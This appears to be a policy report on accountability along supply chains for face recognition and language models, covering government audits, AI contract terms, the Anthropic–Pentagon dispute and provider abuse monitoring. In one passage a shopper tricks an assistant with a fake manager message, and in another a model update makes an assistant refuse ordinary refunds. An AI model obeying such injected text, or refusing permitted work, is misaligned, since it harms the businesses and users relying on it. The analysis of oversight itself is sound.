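FBI officials thought the partners were best placed to evaluate their own systems and had good reason to want them to be accurate. But the states mainly used their systems to catch people applying for licences under false names, and a criminal investigation may need a different level of accuracy. The officials also pointed out that few companies sold the technology and NIST regularly tested it. GAO replied that error rates in NIST's 2014 tests ranged from a few per cent to more than 50 per cent, and that older versions did worse. One state had updated its software only once in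 seven years.

The Department of Justice (DOJ), which includes the FBI, rejected GAO's recommendation to find out whether partners' systems were accurate enough. It argued that the FBI had no authority to set or enforce standards for other agencies' technology. It also considered every available database worth searching, however inaccurate, because specialists reviewed the results by hand.

GAO agreed that the FBI could not and should not set its partners' standards, but wanted it to check whether the results were good enough to use. GAO's position is stronger because a customer can decide whether to rely on a supplier without having authority over it. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, had already checked the quality of passenger data it received from airlines. Manual review is also only a partial safeguard, because a specialist who discards the wrong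 faces still cannot recover the right one if the software misses it.

Other agencies did not know which systems their staff were using. In June 2021 GAO published a survey of 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used face recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 had used systems belonging to non-federal organisations. Only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) kept track of which ones. Without such a record, an agency could not assess the accuracy or privacy risks of every service its staff used.

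GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven agencies in DHS and DOJ that used four commercial and non-profit services between October 2019 and March 2022. None of the seven required training at first. The six with available data ran about 60,000 searches before they had any training requirement. That figure does not show how many searches produced a false match, or whether trained staff would have avoided one.

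The FBI told its AI Ethics Council and its privacy unit that certain staff had to take training before using one of the services. In fact, it only recommended the training, and 10 of the 196 staff who accessed the service had completed it. Both bodies therefore had wrong information about a safeguard inside their own organisation when judging whether the FBI's use of the service met its ethical and privacy standards. An outside supplier would have been even less likely to know that the training was optional.

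GAO uncovered most of this by asking agencies about practices they had not looked into themselves. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that one agency initially denied using outside systems, then learned from a single poll of its staff that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

The three audits produced 42 recommendations.

| Audit | Recommendations | Implemented | No longer valid | Open | Latest status |
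|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's partners and its own system (2016) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | All closed by 2020 |
| Tracking of non-federal systems (2021) | 26 | 17 | 4 | 5 | March 2026 |
| Training, privacy and civil liberties (2023) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | January 2026 for DOJ, June 2025 for DHS |

The FBI met GAO's recommendation about the accuracy of its partners' systems by surveying the partners. According to GAO, 13 of 21 state agencies and the Department of Defense responded, and FBI officials said that no state's response raised concerns. GAO had grounds to close the recommendation because it had suggested relying on partners' own assessments as one option. But the FBI still had no answer from eight state agencies, and those that responded were describing their own systems.

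Tracking has improved more clearly. Eleven of the 13 agencies that lacked a tracking mechanism in 2021 now have one. The other two, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, are both part of DOJ. Postal inspectors, for instance, must now record the name of the system, the date, the employee and the case number. Four recommendations to assess risks no longer apply because the agencies no longer used outside systems or had no plans to use them.

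In December 2023, DOJ issued an interim policy requiring its agencies to track their use of face recognition. GAO then closed its 2023 audit's recommendation that DOJ plan how to issue a policy. DOJ has since put the final version on hold, and the two agencies are waiting for it before they write their own rules. Another audit therefore still lists both agencies as not having done what the policy requires, even though the 2023 audit counts the policy as a success.

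Most of the agencies in the 2023 audit have either introduced training or stopped using the services. HSToday reported that ICE's investigators and the US Marshals Service were the first two to require training. GAO found that by April 2023, three of the other five had stopped using the services and two had continued. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. CBP had not known how much its staff used its two services, and it let both subscriptions expire. The three open recommendations concern privacy requirements. Two of them are for DOJ, which has given no date for meeting them.

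### Identity checks for the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) verifies people's identities before letting them see their tax records and manage payments online. It relies on a private company, ID.me, to do this for its more sensitive services. A taxpayer usually uploads a photograph of an identity document and a selfie, and ID.me's software compares the faces. People who prefer not to send a selfie can join a video call with an ID.me agent.

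GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) describes how the IRS orders ID.me's services under an agreement between its parent department, the Treasury, and V3Gate, a software reseller. ID.me is the integrator, V3Gate is an additional intermediary, and the IRS is the deployer. Taxpayers are both the end users and the people affected. The IRS committed $234.7 million to these orders between June 2021 and April 2025.

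The contract terms were strict about privacy. After criticism from Congress and others in 2022, the IRS adopted 12 directives that, among other things, required ID.me to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours and video chat recordings within 30 days. ID.me also had to prove that it had deleted them. ID.me officials objected that the directives were not based on data and had made fraud harder to fight.

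IRS staff checked the deletions by visiting an ID.me site in Virginia and reviewing the deletion code, which passed. They also compared ID.me's usage figures with the IRS's own access logs.

The performance terms required regular reports and meetings but did not commit ID.me to any goals set by the IRS. The IRS paid only for people whose identity ID.me successfully verified, which V3Gate thought would encourage good performance. This does encourage ID.me to help genuine taxpayers through the process, but the company earns no fee for correctly turning away a fraudster.

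The IRS had a dashboard that showed how many people attempted verification, how many succeeded and how many were probably fraudsters. It also showed the step at which people failed or gave up, how long verification took and what it cost per user. IRS officials received weekly reports and met the companies every two weeks.

The IRS could not show GAO any measurable goals of its own, or any evaluation that used the dashboard data. The dashboard's "true pass rate" leaves out probable fraudsters and people who abandon the process. Suppose 100 people start, 20 give up, ID.me flags 10 as probable fraudsters and 63 of the other 70 pass. The true pass rate is 90 per cent, although only 63 of the 100 got through. That might be the right measure of the software's performance, but it would not show whether honest taxpayers gave up because the form was confusing. The IRS had not decided which of these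 to measure, or what result would be good enough.

Officials also could not explain how the data circulated within the IRS or confirm that it reached the right people. They were relying on ID.me to judge whether its own changes had worked. Some of those changes seem to have been useful, such as extra support for people in Puerto Rico. ID.me was also an improvement on the agency's previous system. The IRS commissioner told Congress in 2022 that about 70 per cent of people got through, compared with about 40 per cent before.

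The lack of goals resulted partly from how the IRS bought the service. In March 2021 Congress ordered it to set up an online portal for advance child tax credit payments as soon as practical. The IRS saved time by ordering the software and support under an existing Treasury agreement. Officials said the rules did not require such orders to include a plan for assessing performance. A separate, smaller contract for ID.me's fraud reports, worth $8.2 million, did include a plan with performance standards and ways of checking them.

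The audit also found that ID.me's use of AI was missing from the inventory that federal agencies must keep of their AI systems, including those they buy from contractors, even though ID.me openly described it on its website. The IRS officials in charge of AI oversight thought the rules probably applied, but an official who worked with ID.me in a different part of the agency did not know that. As a result, the IRS had not put the software through its own checks on accuracy, reliability and taxpayers' rights.

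GAO made four recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them. GAO closed one after the IRS added two ID.me uses to the inventory in September 2025 and began putting them through its oversight process. The other three were still open in GAO's latest update. Officials had called the Treasury agreement's scheduled expiry in August 2025 an opportunity to strengthen oversight, but the goals were still in draft in May 2026. The IRS planned to adopt them by July 2026 and to have procedures for evaluating vendors and sharing their data by October. A later GAO audit of the IRS's AI work recommended quality checks on inventory entries and clearer internal communication so that every use gets listed.

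Replacing ID.me would not have been easy. Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025) reports that the IRS promised a government-run alternative after the 2022 criticism, but three years later taxpayers still had only ID.me for these services. The obvious candidate was Login.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for other federal agencies. Login.gov did not meet the required standard until October 2024, and the GSA's inspector general found in 2023 that the GSA had misled customers about this. The IRS would have needed to check a government supplier's claims much as it needed to check ID.me's.

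### The cases against the four conditions

The table shows whether the government agency in each case met the four conditions of an accountable chain: duty, sight, control and consequences. The conditions are applied to the agency because the public would expect it to be accountable.

| Case | Duty | Sight | Control | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport face matching (CBP) | Yes | Partial: match rates, but no audits of partners for about three years | Partial: needed airlines to volunteer | GAO's report and follow-up |
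| Perceptics breach (CBP) | Yes | No: learned of it from the news | Yes: could have blocked USB drives | Inspector's report, criticism in Congress |
| FBI's outside partners | Disputed by DOJ | No: never asked about accuracy | Partial: could stop using a partner's results | GAO's report and follow-up |
| Untracked outside systems (13 agencies) | Yes | No: kept no record | Yes: could set rules for staff | GAO's report and follow-up |
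| Searches without required training (7 agencies) | Yes, but no training rule at first | Partial: CBP did not know how much staff used the services | Yes: could require training | GAO's report and follow-up |
| Identity checks (IRS) | Yes, but no performance goals | Yes: detailed data that it did not evaluate | Partial: had only one supplier | GAO's report and follow-up |

The agencies usually had more control over these systems than information about them. Several could have fixed the problem by instructing their own staff or changing their own equipment, but they hadn't looked for it. The IRS was the exception. It had the information but no standard for judging it, so more reporting by ID.me would not have helped until the IRS set one.

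The consequences were mild in every case. GAO and inspectors general can question officials and publish what they find, but they cannot force an agency to act. Those powers are enough to meet Bovens's definition of accountability, and most of the agencies eventually made changes. Perceptics is the only contractor in these audits that lost work, and it was eligible for federal contracts again within four months.

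These cases are not a fair sample of government contracts. The inspector opened the Perceptics review because of a breach, and members of Congress requested the FBI and IRS audits after both agencies had drawn criticism over privacy. Programmes that ran smoothly were less likely to be audited, so the cases can show how accountability gaps arise but not how common they are. The 2021 survey comes closest to measuring how common they are, because GAO put the same questions to 42 agencies without selecting them for known problems. Of the 14 that used face recognition in investigations, 13 could not say which outside systems their staff used.

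## How contracts divide duties between model provider, integrator and deployer

In the government cases, the agency usually wrote the rules, but a company that rents a language model normally accepts the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when a customer first uses the service, and Anthropic can change them by posting a new version 30 days in advance. The terms nonetheless treat neither side as the drafter, which helps Anthropic because courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it.

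### What the customer promises

If the software firm behind the retailer's shopping assistant buys access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, directly from Anthropic, the firm is the customer under Anthropic's terms. It may build Claude into products for its "own customers and end users", all of whom the terms call "Users". The retailer and the shopper are therefore both "Users", although the retailer decides what the assistant is for and the shopper only types into it.

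Users must comply with Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries when they use Claude. The retailer and the shopper have not signed anything with Anthropic, so the software firm is responsible for all activity under its account. If somebody sues Anthropic because a user broke the usage policy, the firm must defend the case and pay any judgment. OpenAI uses similar wording in an agreement for federal buyers, who promise not to let their end users break OpenAI's policies.

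These clauses are weaker than the flow-down clauses in the Perceptics case because they make the software firm pay for a user's breach but do not require it to copy the rules into its contract with the retailer. The firm still has a good financial reason to copy them. If it doesn't, the retailer may have agreed only to a price and a level of service, and may never have seen the usage policy.

The terms require the firm to warn users that factual statements in Claude's answers may be wrong and need checking. The firm must also judge whether the answers suit its purpose and where a person should review them. Leaving that judgment to the firm makes sense for a shopping assistant, since the firm can ask the retailer about its refund policy. It is more questionable for a product that advises patients on medicines, because the firm needs to know how often the model makes dangerous mistakes, and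 Anthropic gives no warranty that the answers are accurate.

The software firm can sell an assistant that runs on Claude, but it cannot resell access to Claude itself without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's *Business Terms* similarly forbid customers to resell or lease access to their accounts. These bans stop customers from adding another layer of buyers unknown to the provider. In practice, selling a product can be hard to distinguish from reselling access, because some products do little more than pass requests from a text box to the provider's model.

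### What the provider can do about a breach

Anthropic's standard terms require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including to verify who the customer is and how it uses the service, but they contain no audit right like CBP's. If Anthropic asked about phishing emails, it would get the software firm's account of what the retailer was doing. The contract gives Anthropic no power to question the retailer or inspect its records.

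Anthropic can suspend a customer's access much more easily than it can end the contract for a breach. It has to give 30 days' notice to end the contract, and the customer can prevent this by fixing the problem in that time. But it can suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer, or any user, is breaking the rules. It has to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, and it is not liable for the resulting losses.

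Suspension may affect businesses that did nothing wrong. If the software firm serves 40 retailers through one account and one of them is sending phishing emails, suspending the account shuts down all 40 retailers' assistants. The terms allow Anthropic to suspend only part of the service, but to do that it must be able to tell the retailers' requests apart. A provider that can't must either cut off the other 39 retailers or let the emails continue while the firm investigates.

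The financial terms are uneven too. They cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude liability for lost profits and lost business. If the firm paid $60,000 in that period and lost a $1 million contract because of a fault in Claude, it could not recover the contract's value and could claim at most $60,000 for any other loss.

The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. Anthropic's indemnity covers intellectual property claims, such as a copyright suit over something Claude wrote. The customer's indemnity covers claims related to its own or its users' inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy. So the contract puts no limit on what the software firm might owe because of a retailer's misuse, while Anthropic's liability to the firm for a harmful answer that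 infringes nobody's copyright is normally capped at a year's fees. Neither side has to indemnify the other for claims that arise from the other's own misconduct or breach. An indemnity determines which company bears the cost, but does not by itself reduce what an injured person can claim.

An indemnity can also give integrators a reason to keep safety features on. OpenAI's *Service Terms* withdraw the intellectual property indemnity from API customers who disable, ignore or fail to use the relevant filters and safety features. This incentive is limited to intellectual property claims.

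The table sets out how Anthropic's terms treat each party in the retailer's chain.

| Role | Main duties and powers | Who can enforce the duties under these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Must not train models on the customer's content; must cover intellectual property claims; may suspend access | The software firm, through arbitration |
| Integrator (software firm) | Must follow the usage policy, warn users, judge whether outputs are suitable and answer requests for information; must cover claims over users' misuse; may not resell access | Anthropic, through suspension, termination or arbitration |
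| Deployer (retailer) | May use Claude only within the usage policy, but has signed nothing with Anthropic | Anthropic, only by acting against the software firm |
| End user (shopper) | Same limits as the retailer | Anthropic, only by acting against the software firm |

A retailer that rented Claude directly would be both integrator and deployer and take on all the duties in the second row. If Anthropic and the software firm disagree about who was to blame for phishing emails, they must first try to settle and then go to a private arbitrator, so the victims could not question either company.

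### Buying through a cloud platform or reseller

A model provider can contract directly with customers who reach its model through another company's platform. Anthropic's terms for customers using Claude through Google's Vertex cloud platform were an agreement between Anthropic and the customer (Anthropic, 2024). Its undated terms for Amazon's Bedrock platform have the same structure. A software firm that accepted either set of terms made promises about its conduct to Anthropic, as well as dealing with the cloud company.

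Many federal agencies similarly order software through Carahsoft, a reseller, under contracts arranged by the General Services Administration. A version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for these orders makes the agency Anthropic's customer, although the order is between the agency and Carahsoft.

These direct agreements give Anthropic the right to enforce its rules against the cloud customer without going through Google or Amazon. But they bind only that customer, not the retailer or its shoppers. The right is also of limited use if the cloud company holds the account records and Anthropic cannot see the breach. Whether Anthropic can see it depends on how the platform monitors and stores traffic.

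### Three layers of instructions

These contracts assign responsibility for the assistant's behaviour, but several parties shape it. The model provider trains the model to follow certain rules and may add filters that block some requests. The integrator adds a system prompt, which the shopper does not see, and the shopper then types a request.

Providers generally train their models to put the provider's rules first, the system prompt second and the user's request third. If the system prompt limits refunds to 30 days and a shopper demands one after 60, the assistant should refuse. Training makes refusal likely but does not guarantee it, and a shopper who pastes in a fake message from the store manager may get the refund.

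Each layer can change without the people responsible for the others finding out. The software firm might shorten the refund period in the system prompt by mistake, and the retailer would learn of it when customers complained. The provider might install a new version of the model that is more cautious about payments, and the assistant would start refusing ordinary refund requests even though the software firm's instructions hadn't changed. The shopper with the invented message has changed the assistant's behaviour for one conversation, and neither company will know unless a person or program checks the transcript.

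The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into the provider's limits in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court record contains no indication that the agency thought the limits were malicious or careless.

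A retailer's staff notice when a model refuses their requests, but they are less likely to notice when it becomes more willing to write phishing emails, because they don't ask for them. A 2025 OpenAI agreement requires OpenAI to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do. An update that weakened a safeguard might not trigger that notice, because it might not reduce anything the customer was using.

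### Claude in US defence systems

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested how a provider's rules apply to a powerful customer it reaches through an intermediary. Court papers describe the arrangement in unusual detail.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military, according to the court's earlier *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partners' platforms. In July 2025 it also signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the model provider, Palantir an integrator and the Pentagon the deployer.

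Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for Pentagon work. By January 2026, the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a version that allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, change a model that was already running or shut it down. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, adds that the company could influence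 the Pentagon's use of a model only before the model went into operation.

Anthropic therefore had rules but could not tell whether the Pentagon followed them. Palantir may have known more, but the court's account does not establish what Palantir could see. The Pentagon had both knowledge and control, so the party the rules were meant to restrain was also the one best placed to monitor and enforce them. Neither side seems to have regarded this as a problem until early 2026. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the two bans were in force, and it had not identified the company as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

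### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

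Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do business with the company.

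Hegseth's formal decision followed on 3 March and relied mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also complained in the memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in an operation even though their contract with the Pentagon's main contractor allowed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

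It is unclear what the executive asked, and the court in California could not tell from the record whether the concern was about Claude's reliability, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

The episode matters for supply chains whatever the executive said. A provider that cannot see how a customer uses its software can do little but ask the intermediary, and Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about their use. The Pentagon treated the question as evidence that the provider might withdraw its software. An intermediary that expects its biggest client to react this way has a strong reason to pass on little information.

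### Two rulings and a pending request

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that pose a supply chain risk, but they define that risk differently.

On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge found that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

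The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny reports that the court, by two votes to one, read the law as covering anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The judges wrote that the decision "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

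The two courts considered different kinds of control. The California court stressed that a model does not change once deployed and that Anthropic cannot access it. Responding to the same point, the appeals court said that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic decides how to train them. Both are right about the technology. A customer can test each new version before using it, as the Pentagon does, but still depends on the provider to make one that does what the customer wants.

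Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors cannot use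 Claude on Pentagon work.

### Who should set the limits

Amodei defended the provider's position by telling Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

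The Pentagon based its case on authority. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges at the appeal hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI models was itself a reason for the Pentagon to worry about a vendor it did not trust.

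Anthropic conceded part of this. Amodei wrote publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company that sells a model for most purposes may refuse to sell it for two others.

The provider's argument is strongest on autonomous weapons, because the argument there is about whether the product works. Even there, the provider lacks some relevant knowledge. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version of Claude on simulated tasks without Anthropic's supervision, and the Pentagon knows far more about the weapons and the battlefield. A sensible buyer would still want a very good reason to overrule a manufacturer who warned that its product was unsafe for a particular job.

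The provider's position on surveillance is harder to defend as a general rule. If the law has not kept up with AI, elected legislators should change it. A company's policy is a poor substitute, since no voter chose it and the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it loosened its terms for national security customers. But the Pentagon's appeal to democratic authority is also weaker than it sounds. Voters cannot judge a classified programme they have never heard of, and the FBI and CBP audits showed how long an agency can go without checking its own use of a technology. Permitting "all lawful uses" also leaves the agency's own lawyers to decide, at least at first, what is lawful.

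Anthropic could not have detected a breach under either version of the contract. With the two bans in place, a leak or court case that exposed mass surveillance would still have given it grounds to object and to withhold the next version of Claude. Under the Pentagon's wording, it would have had those grounds only if the surveillance was also illegal.

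## What a model provider can see of use behind an intermediary

Anthropic could not read anything the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov, but that arrangement was unusual. When a business rents a model, software normally screens the requests, though it may not belong to the company that made the model. Suppose the fraudster on the retailer's website asks the shopping assistant for an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords. How much the model provider learns depends on where the software firm rents the model and on what terms.

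### One request, four arrangements

The provider sees most when the software firm rents the model directly. The fraudster's request reaches the provider's computers together with the system prompt, and the provider's software screens both the request and the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps this text for up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its rules. It can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30-day limit, with an exception for text the company needs to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

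OpenAI treats exclusion from human review as a special arrangement, which implies that its reviewers can read ordinary logs. Even so, the provider knows only the software firm's account. The system prompt may include the retailer's name, but it won't identify the person who typed the request.

Some customers get approval for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store requests or outputs after it responds. The provider's software still examines the fraudster's request as it arrives. Anthropic keeps the results from its classifiers, the programs that score text for signs of harm, and may also keep the text if they flag it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that staff cannot review customers' content under its version, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. If no classifier flags the phishing email at the time, neither company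 can read it later.

When a software firm rents OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft, not OpenAI, monitors how the firm uses them. Microsoft runs the models on its own computers and does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI. Its software looks for signs of recurring abuse and may select a sample of a customer's text for review, first by AI and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Some customers can apply to have storage of their text and human review switched off, though Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

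Claude also runs on Azure's computers, but according to Microsoft, Anthropic operates it and is responsible for processing the data. InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged content can leave Azure for review by Anthropic's safety staff. If two software firms both rented models from Azure, only the one using Claude would therefore be visible to the company that made its model.

Anthropic again cannot see the text on Bedrock, the model rental platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS processes the data, and its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that model providers cannot enter the accounts in which AWS runs their models. An older edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to give model providers anonymised classifier statistics. Anthropic might have learned from these statistics that phishing was increasing on Bedrock, but not who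 was responsible. Google lets customers choose between a version of Claude that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages.

A provider may learn nothing about how a model is used inside a customer's closed network, as with Claude Gov. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are in the same position once a customer runs a copy on its own computers.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text, and for how long | Who screens it | Who may read it | What reaches the model provider |
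|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Model provider, normally up to 30 days | Model provider | Provider's reviewers | Everything the integrator sends |
| Direct API with zero data retention | Nobody after the answer, though Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years | Model provider | Anthropic: reviewers, if flagged. OpenAI: nobody, apart from suspected child abuse images | The text during processing, then classifier results |
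| OpenAI model on Azure | Microsoft, if it selects the text for human review | Microsoft | Microsoft employees | No text |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff | No text |
| Claude Gov in the Pentagon's systems | The Pentagon's side, with no published period | A monitor inside the system | People the Pentagon authorises | Nothing |

### Stricter rules for the newest models

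Fable 5.2 has its own row because Anthropic applies stricter rules to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. By default, requests and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days wherever a customer gets these models, and ordinary zero data retention is not available. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

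Anthropic retains conversations because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples. A request to look for weaknesses in one company's network may be routine security work, but requests from the same account about 30 unrelated companies in a week probably aren't. The provider can notice the difference only if it still has the earlier requests. Anthropic's staff cannot normally open the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read those that software flags, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

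Customers objected. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the change, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. AWS at first offered the model on Bedrock only to customers who agreed to share data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the text had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model on the platform.

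AWS has since dropped that condition. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores the text for up to 30 days and its own staff may review it, because Anthropic requires human review. Anthropic has therefore gotten AWS to look for misuse, but it does not receive the text and depends on AWS to report what it finds. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, according to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

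In September 2026 Anthropic offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer can keep the stored text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic's software searches the text for patterns of misuse. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business purposes. AWS plans to end this exemption on Bedrock on 31 December 2026.

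OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier and presented it as a way to avoid a retention rule. It also looks for patterns across related requests in storage that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. The difference is smaller than that headline suggests, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs that people cannot normally read. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may keep flagged text and have people read it. Anthropic attaches its stricter rule to the model, whereas OpenAI decides customer by customer.

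### From flags to decisions

Abuse monitoring begins with classifiers that score requests and outputs. Some run while the model is answering and can stop the answer. Others run later on stored text and can take earlier requests into account. The monitoring system then adds up the flags for each account, because one odd request may be a student's question, whereas 50 in a day deserve attention. Reviewers read some of the flagged text, and the provider decides whether to do nothing, send a warning or restrict access.

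Reviewers are necessary because misuse is rare, so even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a provider might handle 10 million requests, of which 100 are misuse. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other requests would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
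|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of the 10,095 flags, only 95 are genuine, or about 0.9 per cent. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 336 hours. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would add only five genuine flags. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 100,000.

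Counting flags by account is more effective. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 customers who send 1,000 each, and one customer is responsible for all 100 misuses. An innocent customer gets one false flag on average, while the misuser gets about 96. A reviewer who opened only accounts with ten or more flags would find the misuser and, if false alarms fell at random, would almost never open an innocent customer's account.

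In practice, some legitimate customers trigger more false positives than others. A company that trains security staff may repeatedly set off a phishing classifier because it writes sample phishing emails for its courses. Its flag count looks like a criminal's, and a reviewer has to read the text to tell the two apart. Under zero data retention, a provider that keeps only classifier results can still count an account's flags, but it may have no text to review when the count looks suspicious.

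### When one account serves thousands of people

Counting flags by account works well when each account belongs to one user, but an integrator's account may serve thousands. Suppose the software firm sends 10 million requests a month on behalf of 100,000 shoppers, and 400 of those requests, or 0.004 per cent, come from the fraudster. With the same classifier, the firm's account collects about 10,380 flags instead of the 10,000 it would collect without the fraudster, an increase that a busy weekend could also cause. A provider that investigated would still have to find the 380 genuine flags among the 10,000 false ones.

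The provider can easily find the fraudster if the software firm attaches a pseudonymous identifier to each request, which lets the provider tell shoppers apart without knowing their names. The average shopper sends 100 requests a month, and only about one shopper in ten gets any false flags, while the fraudster has 380 flags.

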